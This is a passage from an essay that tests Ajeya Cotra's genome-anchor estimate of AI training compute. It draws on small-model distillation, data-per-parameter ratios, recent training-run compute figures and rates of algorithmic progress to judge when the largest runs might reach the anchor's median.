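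The network processes every square of the puzzle on each run, so on a 30-by-30 grid a parameter is used in several hundred thousand operations. That is not far below the million or more per pass that the architecture reading requires. Cotra doubted that anyone would soon design a useful network like this, but someone has now done so at a small scale. The network can't read, hold a conversation or write a program, and each type of puzzle needs its own trained copy. For the ARC tests, the training data include worked examples from the same puzzles the network is tested on.

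Looping alone also couldn't give a genome-sized language model brain-like processing power. At five tokens per second, each token would need over a million loops. Each loop depends on the one before it, so they have to run in order. Even at ten thousand loops per second, one subjective second would take 11 minutes, and a training episode of five and a half subjective years would last more than 3,000 years. Most of the parameter reuse would have to happen in parallel, as in a convolutional network. Nobody knows what a general-purpose model would do with that much parallel computation and so few parameters.

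### Teachers and training data

Small models get much of their ability from other models. For VibeThinker-3B, Xu and colleagues started with a network that Alibaba had already trained. They collected problems with reliable answers, rewrote them to produce new ones, and had stronger "teacher" models solve each problem several times. If a new problem had no known answer, they used the teachers' most common answer. They then trained the small model to imitate the teachers' reasoning step by step, a method called distillation. After that, they trained it by trial and error, mostly on problems it solved about half the time.

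OpenBMB trained MiniCPM5-2B on 400 billion tokens of worked reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning to produce 16 specialist models in subjects such as mathematics, programming and writing, and distilled them into the final model. The reinforcement learning and distillation together added about 11 points on tests of reasoning and general ability.

Imitating a teacher is much easier than discovering a method. A model working alone on a maths problem gets only about one bit of feedback per attempt, whereas a teacher's solution shows it what to write at each of thousands of steps. The genome anchor assumes a search that gets its feedback after years of experience and has no teacher to copy. VibeThinker-1.5B shows that good values exist for 1.5 billion parameters, but its $7,800 cost excludes the larger models and the original network, so it's a poor guide to the cost of finding such values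 from scratch. The genomic bottleneck experiments had the same weakness, since they relied on ordinary training of a large network for most of the search.

The large models also had help, because they learned from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. No language model has had to find intelligence the way natural selection did. That is partly good news for forecasting, because developers will always have human text to start from. But it means the success of language models can't confirm an estimate of how hard it would be to find intelligence without that help.

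Developers also train small models on far more data than Cotra's formula suggests. Liquid AI (2026) trained its roughly 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5 models on 28 trillion tokens, up from 10 trillion for the previous generation. That is more than 20,000 tokens per parameter. The DeepMind team's ratio was 20, and the genome anchor's median implies only two or three data points per parameter.

Developers do this because a small model is cheap to run afterwards. A larger model would reach the same ability with less training. The architecture reading doesn't allow that choice, though. If getting the most out of so few parameters took 23,000 years-long data points for each one, the bill would be:

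1.7e24 × 7.5e8 × 23,000 ≈ 3e37 FLOP

This is ten thousand times the anchor's median and close to the long-horizon network's 1e38. It is probably too pessimistic, because a simulated life should teach a model far more than one token does. Still, small models have kept improving with far more data than the formula implies they need, which seems a real problem for an estimate that relies on the formula at exactly this size.

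### The estimate against actual training runs

Developers rarely publish how much computation their largest models took to train, but they sometimes publish enough to work it out. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, quotes Thinking Machines as saying that its Inkling model uses 41 billion parameters at a time and trained on 45 trillion tokens:

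6 × 4.1e10 × 4.5e13 ≈ 1.1e25 FLOP

The largest training runs use much more computation. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, the computation used in the largest runs grows 3.6-fold a year. If that continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 3e27 FLOP, though the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

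The anchor's estimate of 3e33 FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms, so it must be lowered to account for six years of algorithmic progress. The table shows the estimate adjusted at Cotra's rate of progress and at the measured rate.

| Algorithmic progress since mid-2020 | Genome anchor's median | Compared with a run of 3e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3e33 | 1,000,000 times as much |
| Halving every three years | 7e32 | 230,000 times as much |
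| Threefold a year | 2.7e30 | 900 times as much |

The assumed rate of progress is uncertain, and it changes the answer more than almost any of the arguments about genomes do. Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and a hard one. Cotra relied mainly on image recognition, an easy task. Training a genome-sized network on simulated lives would be a hard task, which suggests fast progress, but hardly anyone is working on it, which suggests slow progress.

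A 3e27 FLOP training run with 2026 algorithms is equivalent to about 3e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 300 times the lifetime anchor's median and a third of the short-horizon neural network anchor's. Models trained on this scale answer nearly all of GPQA Diamond, play unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, and can do software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. They aren't yet transformative in Cotra's sense, since the world economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, so the genome anchor's estimate hasn't failed. But these models already have much of the ability to learn new skills that was supposed to require years-long training, with about a thousandth of the computation.

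One likely reason is that Cotra assumed too much processing power. At five tokens per second, Inkling performs about 4e11 FLOP per subjective second, which is 1/24,000 of her 1e16. Putting that number into the genome anchor lowers its median to about 1.2e29 FLOP even with 2020 algorithms, or 40 times the largest current run. (Applying the full allowance for algorithmic progress on top would count some of the same improvement twice, because getting more out of a smaller model is part of what better algorithms do.)

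The horizon may be too long as well. Astral Codex Ten argues that few human projects take years of unbroken work, and that people can divide most of those that do into shorter pieces. AI companies, for example, finish long projects even though employees often leave within a year or so. The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI systems would need to handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months before they could seriously speed up their own development. A horizon of two months instead of five and a half years would cut the anchor's estimate about thirtyfold and shrink the gap in the table from a factor of 900 to about 30. The shorter horizon would also weaken the comparison with evolution.

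If Cotra's horizon and processing power are left unchanged, the 900-fold gap would still close fairly soon at recent rates. More computation and better algorithms have together improved the largest training runs about 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate the runs would reach the anchor's median in late 2029. If algorithms could not improve any further, as Cotra's thousandfold limit implies, larger runs alone would reach it in early 2032.
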